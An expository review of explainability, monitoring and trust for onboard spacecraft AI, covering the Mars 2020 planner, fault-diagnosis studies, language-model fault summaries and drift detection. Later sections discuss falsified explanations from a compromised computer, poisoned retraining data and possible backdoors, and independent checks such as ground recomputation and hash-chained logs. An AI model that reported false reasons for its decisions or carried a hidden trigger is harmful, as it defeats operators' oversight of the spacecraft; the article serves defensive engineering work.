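*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. More than 150 staff had completed training before it took over. Staff needed training partly because the planner doesn't look for the best schedule. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators had to learn that activities usually start as early as the rules allow, even if that wastes energy.

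The tools don't explain everything. Engineers worked around hardware limits in ways that users can't see, so the rover seems at times not to "obey the laws of physics", as Hazelrig and colleagues admit. The mission was also still using three power models that disagreed with one another. The team goes back to the older method of fixed, timed commands when recovering from safe mode or updating the flight software.

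A planner that adapts well can hide ageing hardware. If a worn heater needs 40 minutes instead of 20, the planner can start it earlier, and every activity still succeeds. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn about this in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* and recommend sending down compact snapshots of the planner's state, which operators can compare with simulations. In a trial lasting several days, spacecraft operators used mock-ups of tools for this to run an imaginary tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. The team reports that the operators could interpret the spacecraft's decisions confidently, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct interpretations.

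### Do explanations lead to better diagnoses?

Two experiments measured how well people diagnosed spacecraft faults. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an AI assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked one session with explanations and one without. The team measured correct diagnoses and time taken, and performance was better with explanations.

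Trust was also higher with explanations, but the assistant's accuracy did not significantly affect trust. With about ten people at each level of accuracy, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result suggests that people may not trust an inaccurate assistant much less than an accurate one.

The second experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations described in words how likely each diagnosis was, while advanced ones gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did significantly worse when the AI's diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Drift also produces uncertain cases, so detailed reasons are probably most worth transmitting when a satellite is ageing. However, the faults were simulated, and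 a team that has flown one spacecraft for ten years may gain less.

Research on onboard methods has concentrated on whether the explanation fits the fault. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, studied a network that monitors four reaction wheels through 16 telemetry channels. When it raises an alarm, a small extra program compares the network's internal activity with 50 clusters learned from labelled examples. Suppose an alarm belongs 80% to a cluster in which wheel 2 caused 90% of the examples, and 20% to one in which it caused 40%. The program then gives wheel 2 a probability of

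0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

This method takes little extra computing, so it could run on board. But the team created the faults by altering real telemetry, and the program can only choose among the labels engineers gave it, so it would assign one of those labels even to a new kind of fault.

A detector can also be good at detecting faults without showing which channels they began in. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, using 215 recordings from a cloud-storage system, each with 171 channels. For three of the best detectors, they ranked the channels by how much each added to the alarm score. The rankings were barely better than random at identifying the channels where the fault began. The worst results came from disk failures, which affected only a few channels. Spacecraft telemetry may be easier, but an operator shouldn't assume that the fault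 began in the channel that added most to the score.

### Fault summaries from language models

A language model can turn alarms and telemetry into a short report. Boeing (2026) announced a prototype that runs a small open model on space-grade hardware. It is meant to summarise problems and suggest fixes when a spacecraft can't contact the ground, and to carry out a limited set of tested actions under safety rules. The announcement includes no test results.

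*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes a language model that answers operators' questions about a spacecraft's power system. The model can call conventional analysis tools and cites readings in its answers. In one example, it reports a charging current of 2.226 amperes, within the permitted range of 0 to 3.5. Operators can check a statement like that against the telemetry, but not a summary such as "the battery looks healthy".

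Stanzione and colleagues also tested five general-purpose language models on the cloud-storage recordings. Most of the models reported a fault in nearly every recording, including normal ones. When asked to name one affected channel, the models were right only 1–2% of the time on average. They answered in a single step without analysis tools, so the test is weak evidence about systems that can run calculations first. It still supports having conventional software find the fault and using the language model only to describe it. The model's report should link each claim to a reading, and the satellite should keep the readings.

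### Convincing explanations that are wrong

A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, erasing what they had learned. Some heat-map methods still produced nearly the same maps, because they mainly traced edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, failed. Engineers can run the same test on their own model before launch and reject any method whose maps barely change.

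Passing a check doesn't prove that a heat map is right, so operators also need to test individual explanations. If an explanation attributes the model's score to the battery thermometer, engineers can replace the thermometer's reading with a normal one and rerun the model. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is probably wrong, or another sensor carries the same information.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* checked LIME and SHAP against simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults whose causes were known. Both methods did well when the fault detector was well trained and worse when it performed poorly. Explanations are therefore likely to become less reliable as a model drifts, which is when operators need them most.

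Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that engineers should use models people can read directly, rather than add separate explanations to opaque ones. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Temperatures, voltages and currents are such quantities, so a readable model should be the first choice for battery alarms and other protective functions. The case for readable models is weaker for images, where a single pixel means little and deep networks have a clearer advantage.

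Even a faithful explanation of a system's decision can rest on a false reading. The Hitomi space telescope sped up its wheels to counter a rotation that its control system had wrongly detected. A faithful explanation would have given that rotation as the reason, although the telescope was still.

### Checks that do not rely on the system's own account

An intruder who controls the onboard computer can make it report false reasons for its decisions. Operators need evidence from outside that computer, because the intruder can also change any explanation software running on it.

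Operators who have the input and the signed weights can repeat the calculation on the ground. If the satellite reported a score of 0.2 and the ground copy gives 0.9, something has altered the weights, the input or the report. But the two calculations will agree if an intruder falsified the input before the model received it. A separate circuit that records raw sensor signals and the commands sent to the reaction wheels can expose the falsified input, provided the main computer can't write to the circuit's memory. The ground station also has its own measurements, such as the strength of the radio signal, which gives some indication of where the antenna is pointing.

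Logs also need protection against later changes. Each entry can include the digest of the one before it, and the satellite can send the latest digest to Earth every day. If an intruder rewrites an old entry, every later digest changes and no longer matches the copies on Earth. The same method would protect the log of structural changes in Kaczmarek's proposed detector. It can't protect against entries that were false when the computer wrote them.

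The software for ESA's OPS-SAT VOLT mission combines explanation with an independent check. The mission's single satellite must serve optical communications, quantum key distribution (sending encryption keys with light) and a camera that records many wavelengths. Craft Prospect and GMV developed a planner trained by reinforcement learning and a separate learned fault detector. The mission requires its planning to be explainable, trustworthy and backed by evidence of safety. The developers therefore derive requirements for each AI component from the mission's requirements, define test cases to cover them, and use explanation methods where relevant.

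An onboard supervisor, which its developers designed to be verifiable, checks the AI's plans in real time. If a plan would drain the battery, the supervisor can reject it without an explanation of why the planner chose it. When a decision can't wait for the next contact, this check is better protection than an explanation, which helps only after someone has read it.

### Do attributions give earlier warning of drift?

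Operators could also record each sensor's average contribution every day and look for changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes this kind of monitoring. For 16 sensors, the averages take only 64 bytes a day, but calculating them takes much more computing than a simple test of inputs or outputs.

Attributions can change before the output does. Suppose the battery monitor's starting score is 0.1:

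| Period | Average contribution of temperature | Average contribution of voltage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third year | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A monitor that tracks the average score would miss this change. If temperature keeps rising after voltage has stopped falling, the score will rise later, and the attributions would have given early warning of it.

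Monitoring attributions compares less favourably with monitoring inputs. If the model and the reference set stay fixed, exact attributions change only when the inputs do, so an ideal input test would detect the change at least as early. Real tests have limited data, however, and monitoring attributions may still work better if the model uses only five of 171 channels, because changes in the other 166 don't affect the attributions. Neither method detects concept shift.

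Attributions are more useful for comparing two models on the same inputs, because any difference must then come from the models. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues built a service for ESA that makes this comparison whenever engineers retrain a telemetry forecaster (*Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, 2025). In their example, the old model relied mainly on the normal signal and the retrained one on abnormal peaks, which suggested poisoned data. Legitimate retraining also changes attributions, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. A backdoor also may not show up unless a test input contains its trigger.

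No published study seems to compare how many days of warning each kind of monitor gives on real spacecraft telemetry. Engineers could make this comparison by replaying an old mission's records through all three, each set to the same false-alarm rate. Until then, the simpler tests of inputs and outputs should run on board, and engineers can calculate attributions on the ground for a sample of inputs and for every retrained model.
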